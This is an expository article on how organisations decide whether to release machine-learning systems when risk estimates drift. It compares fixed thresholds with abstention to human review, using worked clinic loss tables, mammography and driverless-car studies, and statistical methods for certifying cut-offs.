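# Release decisions for machine-learning systems whose risk estimates may drift: fixed thresholds, abstention and evidence for revision

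## What is released, and what can drift

Organisations that use machine-learning software where people can get hurt, such as in hospitals or on roads, often decide whether to rely on it by comparing an estimated risk with a preset limit. This method depends on a given estimate continuing to correspond to the same rate of harm. Patients, roads, instruments and the software itself all change after deployment, so harm can come to follow in 10 percent of cases with an estimated risk of 5 percent, while the limit stays the same. The main alternative is a policy that can also abstain, declining to decide and passing the case to a human reviewer, another test or a safe stop. Whichever policy an organisation adopts, it also has to decide what evidence would lead it to revise that policy.

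### Releasing a version and releasing an output

"Release" can mean two separate decisions. A version release is the decision to put a model or software version into use. An output release is the decision to act, without further review, on one output of a system already in use.

Breast screening in the United Kingdom involves both version release and output release. Two people read each mammogram in the National Health Service programme, and Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google software as a replacement for one of them. Version release determines whether the software may read mammograms at all, while output release determines whether its result for one woman's images may count as the second reading. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, makes a version release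 when it approves a configuration of hardware and software for a particular service. An output release happens each time one of its cars turns across traffic with nobody on board ready to take over.

A fixed threshold is a numeric limit that stays the same until someone revises it. The managers of the mammography software trial agreed on one before the study began. The software would pass if it scored no more than five percentage points below the first human reader in both sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of cancer-free women not flagged). On 115,973 women, its sensitivity was 54.1 percent against the reader's 43.7, and its specificity was 94.3 percent against 95.2, so it passed. The sensitivities look low because the study also counted cancers found up to 39 months later.

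For cars, *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a stricter rule, under which failing a single prescriptive test ends the evaluation. Waymo's looser procedure, described by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, uses twelve criteria. The company sets or reconfirms their targets before each evaluation cycle but does not publish them in that paper. The criteria include minimum passing scores for groups of collision-avoidance scenarios and a comparison of predicted collisions per million miles with a human benchmark. Senior staff weigh the results together, and no single criterion dominates.

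Abstaining on a version means withholding the verdict until there is more evidence. The mammography researchers did something close to this when they ran the software at 12 screening sites, where it read 9,266 new cases while human readers alone decided who came back for tests. Waymo can also approve a version for fewer weather conditions, roll it out in phases or cap the miles the fleet may drive. Favarò and colleagues call approval "a much more nuanced decision than a binary pass/fail determination". A mileage cap is not quite abstention, since the public already bears some risk, but the permitted miles provide evidence for or against a wider release.

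For single outputs, a fixed threshold is usually a cut-off on a score. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a Swedish reader study, the software scores each examination from 0 to 100 and uses a cut-off of 40 to determine which to flag. An earlier study chose this cut-off to match the average radiologist's specificity.

An abstention policy adds a fallback to handle the cases the system does not decide. Google's software does not accept mammograms that show breast implants, lack a standard view or fall below a minimum image size. Under the proposed workflow, two human readers would handle those as before. A driverless car can stop, or a remote worker can assist it. Stopping near fast traffic can be dangerous, so Waymo sets target rates for improper stops and for strandings, in which staff have to retrieve the vehicle.

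The mammography exclusions depend on image properties that anyone can list in advance. Other policies abstain when the model's own risk estimate is high or its confidence is low, and drift can make these scores unreliable as triggers for abstention.

### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

A risk estimate is a stated probability of error or harm, for one case or for a whole system. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about five of every 100 cases it puts at 5 percent risk should have the event. In any one set of 100, the count could plausibly range from one to nine by chance, so checking calibration takes many cases. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve of stated against observed risk.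 If only 5 percent of patients have the event, reaching 200 events means following about 4,000 patients.

Two numbers summarise the most common failures. Both come from regressing the observed outcomes on the log-odds of the stated risk. The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

- The calibration intercept measures whether stated risks are too high or too low overall. Its target is 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk.
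- The calibration slope measures whether stated risks are spread too widely or too narrowly. Its target is 1. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, give an example of a slope below 1: a model puts one group of patients near 100 percent when 75 percent of them have the outcome, and another group near 0 when 25 percent do.

Van Calster and colleagues point out that estimates with good values on both measures can still be wrong at some levels of risk. An organisation with a cut-off at 5 percent needs to know how accurate the estimates are around 5 percent.

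Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases that have the event above those that do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Halving every stated risk would ruin calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the cases would stay in the same order.

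A model can therefore rank cases well even when its risk estimates are too inaccurate for a threshold to work as intended. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which an earlier study had tested on two million patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the usual threshold of 20 percent selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment under the well-calibrated QRISK2 and 206 under Framingham, which overestimated risk.

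Policies that abstain need two further measures. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system does not abstain, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If software decides 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 8 of them wrong, its coverage is 80 percent and its selective risk is 1 percent. Neither figure includes mistakes the fallback makes on the other 200 cases. In the British mammography study, the counts of human readings imply coverage of about 93 percent. Some of the excluded cases may have been excluded because follow-up data were missing, which would not matter in ordinary use.

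### Where drift comes from

Drift is a change after deployment in the data, the outcomes or the way people measure them. It can be gradual, abrupt or seasonal, as *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* notes of health care. Its effect on a risk estimate depends mostly on its source:

| Source of drift | What changes | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
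| Different mix of cases | How common each kind of input is | Holds if the model was right for every kind of case | Changes, sometimes for the better |
| Different base rate | How common the outcome is | Fails | Holds |
| Changed relation between inputs and outcome | The risk that goes with given inputs | Usually fails | Often fails too |
| Changed measurement or labelling | The recorded inputs or outcomes | Usually fails | Holds only if the order of the scores survives |
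| Software update | The score | Fails if the scale moves | Holds under pure rescaling, otherwise can rise or fall |

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the standard names for the top three rows: covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. Their example of a different base rate is a model from a hospital where 10 percent of patients have sepsis, which then goes to work in a hospital where 20 percent do. If septic patients look the same in both places, and so do the others, Bayes' rule gives the size of the error:

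new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

The base-rate odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. For a patient with a predicted risk of 5 percent, the odds rise from 1/19 to about 0.118, a risk of 10.6 percent. Among 100 such patients, ten or eleven would develop sepsis instead of five. Every patient's odds rise by the same factor, so their order does not change. On the log-odds scale they all move up by the same amount, so correcting the intercept repairs the model. This is the simplest form of recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities to recent outcomes without retraining the whole model.

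A different mix of cases has the opposite effect and can change discrimination while leaving calibration intact. Van Amsterdam (2024) gives the general argument in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. Calibration depends on how likely the outcome is given the inputs. If a clinic starts to see older patients, and the model was already right about them, its probabilities remain right. Discrimination depends on how the inputs are distributed among people with and without the outcome, which changes with the mix of cases. Patients with similar risks are hard to rank, so a lower AUC at a clinic that sees only such patients need not mean that the model has got worse. Calibration is guaranteed to hold only if the model was perfectly calibrated to begin with and the original data contained the kinds of cases it is now used on.

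On this account, which pattern to expect depends on the direction of cause and effect. Models that forecast an outcome from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol, should tend to keep their calibration when they move between clinics, while models that infer a disease from its symptoms should tend to keep their discrimination. The evidence so far is thin. In a published collection of cardiovascular models, changes in AUC between the original study and later checks varied about eight times as much for forecasting models as for diagnostic ones, which fits the theory. But only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and the collection held no usable figures on calibration, so the prediction about calibration went untested. Real models also mix causes with symptoms, and van Amsterdam concedes that sorting them into two types may be too crude.

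Neither property is guaranteed to hold when the relation between inputs and outcome changes. For example, a new treatment would preserve the ranking if it cut everyone's odds of death by the same factor, but would disrupt it if it helped only the patients who used to be at highest risk.

Changed labelling can look the same in the data. When a new clinical guideline redefines a diagnosis, the recorded outcome changes for some patients whose condition has not. Changed measurement alters the inputs. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an upgrade to image-processing software, hardly visible to the human eye, led an AI reader to recall about four times as many women until staff readjusted its threshold. A shift that raises every score equally does not change the ranking, but hospitals seldom change all their equipment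 at once. The audit found two to seven versions of acquisition software in use for each model of mammography machine. If one machine produces higher scores than another for the same breast, a ranking that pools women from both becomes less accurate.

In the silent trial of the Google software, the AUC stayed at 0.98, but the software's recall rate was 11 to 12 percent, two to three times that of the first human reader. Kelly and colleagues wanted a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the reader's, and they moved the threshold after about two weeks. Such a limit is a revision trigger if the organisation has agreed in advance that crossing it requires a change of threshold, model, scope of use or release status.

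The effects of updating the model itself are harder to detect from outside. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography reader, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The share with the top score of 10 rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent, so a clinic that monitored only its workload would have noticed little. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, 58 moved into the top score and 11 dropped out of it. Of the 200 cancers that appeared between screenings, 90 had the top score under the old version and 89 under the new one, but 23 had entered and 24 had left. The AUC for both groups of cancers combined rose from 0.908 to 0.928, so the new version ranked examinations better overall. But it changed which women scored above the same cut-off, so a threshold chosen for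 the old version needs to be rechecked as part of the new version's release.

How fixed thresholds compare with abstention depends largely on whether the model still ranks cases correctly by risk. If only calibration has failed, the riskiest cases still get the highest scores. A policy that sends the top tenth to a human reviewer therefore keeps sending the right ones, and a fixed threshold works again once someone moves it or recalibrates the model. An abstention rule based on a probability, such as abstaining when the estimated risk is above 5 percent, is itself a fixed threshold and needs the same correction. When discrimination fails, some dangerous cases get low scores. Moving the threshold then mostly trades one kind of error for another, and a system that abstains using the same score will let many of those cases through.

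Different kinds of evidence can settle different parts of this comparison. Mathematics shows what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether a given hospital or city meets them. Experiments and simulations can isolate one source of drift, but the researchers choose how large and how regular it is. Field records show how much real systems drift, though usually several causes are mixed together and outcomes arrive late. Rules and standards establish what organisations have to do, which is weak evidence of what they do in practice. Incident reports can prove that a failure is possible and often explain how it happened, but they cannot give its rate without a count of the cases where no failure occurred.

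## What each policy costs when the risk estimate is wrong

Once an organisation has assigned a loss to each kind of mistake, it can calculate the risk at which it should switch from one action to another. If it also assigns a loss to review, it can calculate the range of risks in which it should abstain. These calculations assume that the true risks are known, but software supplies only estimates. An invented clinic with round numbers is enough to show how much each policy loses when those estimates are wrong.

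Suppose software estimates each patient's risk of having a serious disease, and the clinic either treats the patient or clears them to go home. In arbitrary units, clearing a sick patient is a loss of 100, treating a healthy one is a loss of 10, and a correct decision is no loss.

### The threshold for two actions

If a patient's true risk is *p*, clearing them costs 100*p* on average and treating them costs 10(1 − *p*). Treatment is cheaper when

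10(1 − *p*) < 100*p*

which means when *p* is above 10/110, or about 9.1 percent. In general:

threshold = cost of treating a healthy patient ÷ (cost of treating a healthy patient + cost of clearing a sick one)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold for any two-way decision, including those in which correct decisions also have costs. The threshold depends only on the relative size of the costs, not on how common the disease is or how good the software is. The clinic should therefore treat patients whose true risk is above 9.1 percent, even if either of these drifts.

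Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, prove that if the estimates are perfectly calibrated, no threshold gives a better average result than the one set by the relative harms of the two mistakes. Without perfect calibration, a small error in the estimates can do great harm if one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose treating a healthy patient does 999 times as much harm as treating a sick one does good, so the threshold is 99.9 percent. A model that gives everyone a risk of 100 percent when the true risk is 99 percent is off by only one point, but treating 100 such patients does 99 units of good and 999 units of harm.

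### Chow's rule

The rule for abstaining comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Worn type and noise made some characters hard to identify. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, looked for the decision rule with the lowest expected cost. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the general rule for abstaining, which is to take the action with the lowest expected cost unless abstaining would cost less.

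Suppose the clinic can send a patient to a reviewer who is always right, at a cost of 2 units. Clearing has a lower expected cost than review when 100*p* is below 2, and treating does when 10(1 − *p*) is below 2. The clinic should therefore clear patients below 2 percent, treat those above 80 percent and send the rest to the reviewer. If review cost more than about 9.1 units, the clinic should never use it, because the expected cost of the better action peaks at that value, at the two-action threshold.

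The review band depends on how harmful each mistake is as well as on how uncertain the estimate is. Missing a sick patient is treated as ten times as bad as treating a healthy one, so a patient at 5 percent risk goes to review even though clearing them would be right 95 times in 100, while a patient at 90 percent is treated without review even though that is right only 90 times in 100. When all mistakes are equally bad, the rule reduces to comparing the probability of error with the penalty for abstaining. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers that simpler case, along with the case where reviewers can take only a limited share of the work.

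A penalty for abstaining can be hard to set because, as Franc and colleagues point out, mistakes and reviews may be measured in different units, such as missed disease and hours of staff time. An organisation can instead set a maximum selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest selective risk. In all three versions, the optimal rule is to act when the expected loss is below a cut-off and abstain when it is above. Statistical methods can certify such a cut-off from a sample, as long as new cases resemble the sample.

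Neither policy needs exact probabilities, only estimates that fall on the correct side of each cut-off, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes of Chow's rule. The two-action policy has one cut-off, at 9.1 percent, and the policy with review has two, at 2 and 80 percent.

### Ten thousand patients

The clinic sees 10,000 patients, whom the software sorts into four groups. If its estimates are correct, the losses are:

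| Stated risk | Patients | Without review | Loss | With review | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | Clear | 6,000 | Clear | 6,000 |
| 5% | 3,000 | Clear | 15,000 | Review | 6,000 |
| 30% | 800 | Treat | 5,600 | Review | 1,600 |
| 90% | 200 | Treat | 200 | Treat | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 26,800 | | 13,800 |

In the 5 percent group, for example, 150 of the 3,000 patients are sick. Clearing them all costs 15,000, and reviewing them all costs 6,000. Both policies clear the 1 percent group, even though 60 of its 6,000 patients are sick, because reviewing them all would cost 12,000 to avoid a loss of 6,000.

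Review saves 13,000 overall, but this figure is too high because it assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the clinic's reviewer missed one sick patient in 20, the saving would fall to about 11,000. The upper cut-off would also drop from 80 to 53 percent, because sending a patient who is probably sick to a fallible reviewer is riskier than treating them. Pauker and Kassirer worked out similar cut-offs for ordering a diagnostic test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that these depend on the test's accuracy.

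### When every estimate is too low

In the next case, the true odds of disease triple in every group while the stated risks stay the same. A higher base rate would multiply each patient's odds in this way, but it would also move some patients into higher-risk groups. The calculation ignores that movement and keeps the groups the same size. The losses below are rounded to the nearest hundred. "Recalibrated" means that the clinic has learned the true risks and applies the same cut-offs to them.

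| Stated risk | True risk | Without review | With review | Without review, recalibrated | With review, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 17,600 | 17,600 | 17,600 | 12,000 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 40,900 | 6,000 | 25,900 | 6,000 |
| 30% | 56.3% | 3,500 | 1,600 | 3,500 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | | 62,100 | 25,300 | 47,100 | 19,700 |

Part of the increase would have happened even with correct estimates, because more patients are sick. The wrong estimates account for the rest, which is each policy's loss minus its recalibrated loss. This comes to 15,000 without review and about 5,600 with it. Most of the reduction from review comes from the 5 percent group. Its true risk has risen above 9.1 percent, so the two-action policy now makes the wrong choice for 3,000 people, whereas the policy with review was already sending them to a reviewer. *A framework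 for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* also finds that miscalibration matters most for risks close to the treatment threshold.

The clinic could easily miss the change because its coverage, which depends only on the stated risks, stays at 62 percent. Among the 6,200 patients handled without review, the share of wrong decisions rises from 1.3 to 3.0 percent. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that an optimal system's error rate can be calculated from how often it rejects cases at different cut-offs. After drift, that calculation would still give the clinic the old error rate.

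Comparing the model with treating everybody and treating nobody, a common check, would also fail to reveal the problem. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model beats treating nobody if the disease rate among patients above the threshold is higher than the threshold, and beats treating everybody if the rate among patients below it is lower than the threshold. After the odds triple, those rates are 64 and 6.5 percent, so the clinic's model passes both tests at the 9.1 percent threshold. It still loses 15,000 that recalibration would save. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues) advises checking calibration even when a model beats both policies.

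The clinic could protect itself in advance by choosing a more cautious threshold. Rothblum and Yona derive the threshold that minimises the worst possible shortfall when estimates may be wrong by up to a given amount. If the clinic allows for errors of up to 15 percentage points in any group, their formula lowers the threshold from 9.1 to 3.2 percent, so the clinic treats the 5 percent group. That saves 15,000 if the odds triple but costs an extra 13,500 if nothing drifts.

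The result depends heavily on how much error the clinic expects. The largest error after tripling is 26 points, in the 30 percent group. Allowing for that much error in every group would mean treating everyone, which would cost about 87,700, more than doing nothing about the drift. Rothblum and Yona found a similar problem in data on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, where guarding against the largest error often reduced the model's benefit. They got better results by allowing for the average error instead. In patients who had been short of oxygen, for whom the model was badly calibrated, this removed nearly all the harm from using the model. At the clinic the average error is 6 points, and their formula would leave the threshold at 9.1 percent.

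Drift that triples all the odds is also easy to correct, because one adjustment repairs every estimate. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, consider a classifier that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, so that no single cut-off picks out the right cases for abstention. They propose a separate cut-off for each class, and on optical and radar images of farmland this gave higher accuracy at the same rate of abstention. However, they chose the cut-offs on the same test images they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more cut-offs to adjust.

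### When only the confident estimates are wrong

If the true risk in the original clinic's 1 percent group rises to 4 percent and the other groups stay the same, that group has 240 sick patients instead of 60. Both policies clear the whole group, so each policy's total loss rises by 18,000, to 44,800 without review and 31,800 with it. Review doesn't protect against this drift because the software never sends these patients to the reviewer.

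Better estimates would help only the policy with review. A clinic without review would clear patients at 4 percent anyway, since that is below 9.1 percent. A clinic with review should send them to the reviewer, which would cut its total to 19,800 if it had enough reviewers for 9,800 of its 10,000 patients. The wrong estimates therefore add 12,000 to the total with review, but nothing without it. Abstention still gives the lower total, but miscalibration can raise that total more because abstention depends on a 2 percent cut-off that the two-action policy does not have.

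The reviewers' results would not show the problem either. One remedy is to review a random sample of the patients the software would clear. Reviewing 300 of the 6,000 would cost 600 and find about three sick patients if the true risk were 1 percent, or about 12 if it were 4 percent.

### When gating by confidence helps

Many systems abstain based on a confidence score instead of an expected loss. They act when confidence is above a cut-off and use a fallback otherwise. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows when raising the cut-off makes the remaining decisions more accurate.

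The theorem's condition is that there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence in which decisions are right more often than decisions made with higher confidence. Accuracy above a cut-off is a weighted average of accuracy in the band just above it and accuracy above that band. Raising the cut-off to the top of the band discards the decisions in it, so accuracy falls exactly when those decisions were right more often than the ones that remain. Without inversion zones, accuracy therefore never falls as the cut-off rises.

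Doku also gives a stricter condition, rank-accuracy alignment, which requires that in any pair of cases, the one with higher confidence is at least as likely to be right. A system that meets this condition has no inversion zones, but a system without inversion zones may still fail it. Doku says the mathematics only amounts to requiring that "confidence means what it should". An organisation can check both conditions on data it has kept back from training.

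We can test them on the clinic's two-action decisions, defining confidence as the stated probability that each decision is right. Confidence is only 30 percent for the 30 percent group, because the clinic treats these patients even though most are healthy.

| Stated confidence | Decision | True accuracy, all odds tripled | True accuracy, only the 1% group drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Clear | 97.1% | 96% |
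| 95% | Clear | 86.4% | 95% |
| 90% | Treat | 96.4% | 90% |
| 30% | Treat | 56.3% | 30% |

Before drift, accuracy equals confidence and both conditions hold. After all the odds triple, both fail, because the 90 percent group is right more often than the 95 percent group. Dropping the 90 percent group then lowers the accuracy of the remaining decisions only from 93.6 to 93.5 percent, while the saving from Chow's rule grows from 13,000 to 36,800. When only the 1 percent group drifts, both conditions hold, but both policies lose 18,000 more.

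The conditions are therefore a poor guide to the clinic's losses. They concern only the order of the cases, so checking them would not show that the most confident group has become four times as dangerous. They also count every mistake equally. An organisation whose mistakes differ in severity should rank cases by expected loss, as Franc and colleagues do, but it must still set the cut-off correctly.

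The conditions can detect a confidence score that measures the wrong thing. Doku trained a model to predict film ratings and based its confidence on how many past ratings it had for a film or user. For new users, dropping the least confident quarter of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. But when he trained the model on early ratings and tested it on later ones, dropping the least confident tenth cut the error from 1.027 to 1.021, while dropping a quarter raised it to 1.035. He attributes this to users with long rating histories, who get high confidence scores even if their tastes have since changed.

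Re-estimating the confidence cut-offs on recent ratings gave a slightly higher average error than keeping the old ones (1.032 against 1.028), though nearly all the difference came from the first batch, for which there were no earlier results to learn from. Doku got better results by training five versions of the model and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Dropping the quarter of cases with the most disagreement cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

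These are small differences in film ratings. The rise to 1.035 looks real, since dropping predictions at random kept the error between 1.024 and 1.028. But Doku acknowledges that his evidence of failure under drift comes mainly from this one dataset and he ran no live trial.

### The case for a fixed number

Based on these figures, the clinic should use review and keep its risk estimates up to date. A fixed threshold has other advantages that a table of losses does not show.

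Outsiders can audit a fixed threshold. The British mammography trial set its five-point margin before the study began, so anyone with the results can confirm that the software passed. Outsiders can also check the costs behind a threshold if they are published. This allowed Elkan to find a mistake in the cost table for a well-known set of German credit data. The table counted the lost profit when a bank turned away a good customer but left out the same profit when the bank lent to one. The mistake doesn't change the lending threshold, but it makes the total losses wrong.

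Stating the threshold as a number also makes decisions easier to compare. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, treatment thresholds vary with the weight that individual clinicians and patients give to risks and benefits, and there is no agreed way to set them. If two doctors treat similar patients differently, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the risk or the threshold. Some guideline panels ask their members to state their thresholds. In *Application of GRADE*, one panel's members gave the probabilities of milk allergy at which they would stop testing or start treatment.

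A fixed threshold is also easier to enforce, because a reviewer, regulator or court only has to decide whether a case is above or below the limit, not whether a team's overall judgement was reasonable.

The most important advantage of a fixed limit may be that it is hard to relax under pressure. The benefits of releasing a product tend to come soon and go to the people making the decision, while the harm comes later and falls mostly on others. A team that sets its limit before seeing the results does not yet know whether it will want a looser one. If the product then fails to meet it, someone has to propose changing the limit and put their name to the change, whereas a team that weighs all the evidence together can talk itself into the same release without anyone doing so. This argument is based on incentives, and the clinical studies of thresholds do not test it.

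The argument for a fixed limit is strongest for version release. An approver could also use Chow's rule, assigning losses to approving a bad version, rejecting a good one and running another round of tests. But an organisation approves far fewer versions than a clinic sees patients, so it may never learn whether the versions it gave a 5 percent chance of failure failed 5 percent of the time. A limit on something measurable, such as sensitivity in a trial, is easier to enforce than a limit on a probability nobody can check.

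Abstention also adds another number that people can dispute, the loss assigned to each review. Suppose the clinic has a backlog and raises this number from 2 to 6, although the true loss from a review has not changed. The lower cut-off rises from 2 to 6 percent, so the clinic clears the 5 percent group without review. Reviews fall from 3,800 to 800, and the true total loss rises from 13,800 to 22,800. The loss assigned to missing a sick patient stays the same, and the change could pass for a staffing adjustment. An organisation can guard against this by fixing the review cut-offs in advance as well.

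The main weakness of a fixed threshold is that people can follow it perfectly when it no longer works as intended. After the odds triple, an auditor would find that the clinic had applied its 9.1 percent threshold correctly to all 10,000 patients, even though its losses had more than doubled. A fixed threshold also does not stop a team from lowering the risk estimate, for example by testing on easier cases.

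The threshold on true risk comes from the costs, so the clinic can commit to 9.1 percent for as long as those costs hold. The matching cut-off on the software's score has to move when calibration drifts. After the true odds rise to three times the stated odds, the cut-off should fall from 9.1 to 3.2 percent. If the true odds had instead dropped to a third of the stated odds, it should rise to 23 percent, which to an outsider would look exactly like a clinic relaxing its standards under pressure. The clinic can justify the change only if it agreed beforehand who would recalibrate the software, on which data and how often.

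## What statistical guarantees cover, and when drift breaks them

An organisation can set a cut-off without trusting a model's probabilities. It applies the cut-off to test cases that have known outcomes and were not used to build the model, then counts the wrong decisions. From the results, it can use statistics to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. This upper limit holds even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as future cases resemble the test cases.

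### Certifying one cut-off

Suppose the clinic wants a selective risk of at most 1 percent, counting every wrong decision equally. It applies its cut-off to past patients, sets aside those it would have sent to the reviewer, and finds *k* wrong decisions among the remaining *n*. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result. At 95 percent confidence, it is the value of *p* for which

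probability of *k* or fewer errors in *n* cases, each with error probability *p* = 0.05

With no errors, the left-hand side is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Twenty cases without an error give a bound of 13.9 percent. A bound of 1 percent requires 299 cases without an error, 473 with one error or 628 with two. Only cases the software decides count towards these totals, so a clinic with 62 percent coverage would need about 480 patients to get 299 decided cases.

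*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the bound to language models that can decline to answer a question. It shows that, given the number of accepted answers, the number of wrong ones follows a binomial distribution whose probability is the selective risk. It also offers a simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which is much looser when errors are rare. For 299 cases without an error, this formula gives an upper bound of 7.1 percent on the risk, and reaching 1 percent would take about 15,000 error-free cases.

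The binomial distribution requires independent cases. If the 299 cases were mammograms from 100 women, they would provide less evidence than mammograms from 299 women, because the software's errors on mammograms from the same woman tend to be correlated.

### Choosing among several cut-offs

A clinic that tries many cut-offs and keeps the loosest one that passes is more likely to accept a bad one by chance. Dong and Shinnou correct for this by fixing a list of *K* candidates before seeing any outcomes and dividing the permitted 5 percent chance of a mistake by *K*. With ten candidates, the number of error-free cases needed for a 1 percent bound rises from 299 to 528. The pseudocode in their paper leaves out this division, so software copied from it would lack the proven guarantee.

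Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the division by testing the candidates in a fixed order:

1. Before looking at outcomes, the clinic lists its cut-offs from strictest to loosest.
2. For each cut-off, it calculates a p-value, which here is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true risk were exactly at the limit.
3. It starts with the strictest cut-off and certifies each one whose p-value is at most 5 percent. It stops at the first failure.
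4. It uses the loosest certified cut-off. If even the strictest fails, every case goes to the fallback.

In this invented example, the clinic has 500 held-out cases and a limit of 5 percent:

| Cut-off | Cases accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 1.8% | Certified |
| Second | 250 | 6 | 2.4% | 3.1% | Certified |
| Third | 350 | 12 | 3.4% | 10.6% | Fails, testing stops |
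| Loosest | 450 | 14 | 3.1% | 3.5% | Not tested |

The clinic uses the second cut-off, which has 50 percent coverage. It cannot use the loosest one, even though it would have passed if tested alone. But if the clinic had divided the 5 percent by four, a cut-off would have needed a p-value below 1.25 percent to pass, and none had one.

The fixed order works because the procedure cannot reach a second bad cut-off without certifying the first. The chance of certifying the first bad cut-off is at most 5 percent, so the chance of certifying any bad cut-off is also at most 5 percent. Any order keeps this guarantee if the clinic chooses it without looking at the held-out outcomes, though a poor order may make the procedure stop early. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the same procedure for lists of recommendations, starting with short lists and lengthening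 them until the test fails.

Learn then Test also works when some mistakes are worse than others, as long as the loss has a maximum. The clinic could count a missed patient as ten times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, but it would then need a different formula for the p-value.

### What the 95 percent refers to

The 95 percent guarantee applies to the procedure before anyone sees the held-out data. At most 5 percent of all attempts end with a certified cut-off whose true risk is above the limit. Among only the attempts that end in certification, the share with true risk above the limit can be much higher.

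*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme counterexample. A model is wrong 40 percent of the time at every confidence level, and the limit on the error rate is 20 percent. The only candidate cut-off accepts every case. The developers test this cut-off on 20 cases, and the system abstains on everything unless the upper bound on the error rate is below the limit.

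If a model is wrong in 40 percent of cases and the limit is 20 percent, a system that requires certification on 20 test cases will nearly always abstain. But there is about a one in 27,000 chance that the model gets all 20 cases right, which gives an upper bound of 13.9 percent on its error rate and a false certificate. If a second sample, used to set the final threshold, is equally lucky, the system starts accepting cases and gets 40 percent of them wrong. Since it accepts cases only after a false certificate, the error rate among accepted cases over all possible runs is also exactly 40 percent, twice the limit. Abstaining after a failed certification makes bad releases rare but does not lower their error rate.

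Wang and colleagues also give a general upper limit for the error rate among accepted cases over all runs. If α is the limit and δ is the permitted chance of a false certificate, it is

α + (1 − α)δ ÷ overall coverage

where runs that abstain on everything count as zero coverage. With α at 20 percent and δ at 5 percent, this comes to 25 percent when overall coverage is 80 percent, and 60 percent when it is 10 percent.

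The same problem can affect version release. Suppose a company enforces a 1 percent limit on the error rate by approving any version that makes no errors on 299 fresh cases. Suppose also that nine out of ten candidate versions have a true error rate of 1.1 percent and the rest have 0.5 percent. A bad version passes 3.7 percent of the time and a good one 22 percent, but bad candidates are so much more common that about 60 percent of approved versions are over the limit. These versions are only slightly over it, because much worse ones would seldom pass.

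### Exchangeability and conformal risk control

Clopper–Pearson and Learn then Test assume that held-out and future cases are independent draws from one distribution. Conformal methods need only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out and future cases is equally probable. This condition holds for independent draws from one distribution, but it generally fails when some patients were examined before a change of scanner and others after it.

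Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates, Fisch and colleagues published in 2024, uses exchangeability to limit an average loss. The loss on each case must have a known maximum and must never increase when the cut-off gets stricter. The clinic could count a loss of 1 for a wrong decision that no reviewer sees and 0 for everything else. It would then choose the loosest cut-off for which

(total loss on the *n* held-out cases + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

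The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the next patient. If the patients are exchangeable, the next patient is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so assuming the largest loss for that patient keeps the expected loss within the limit.

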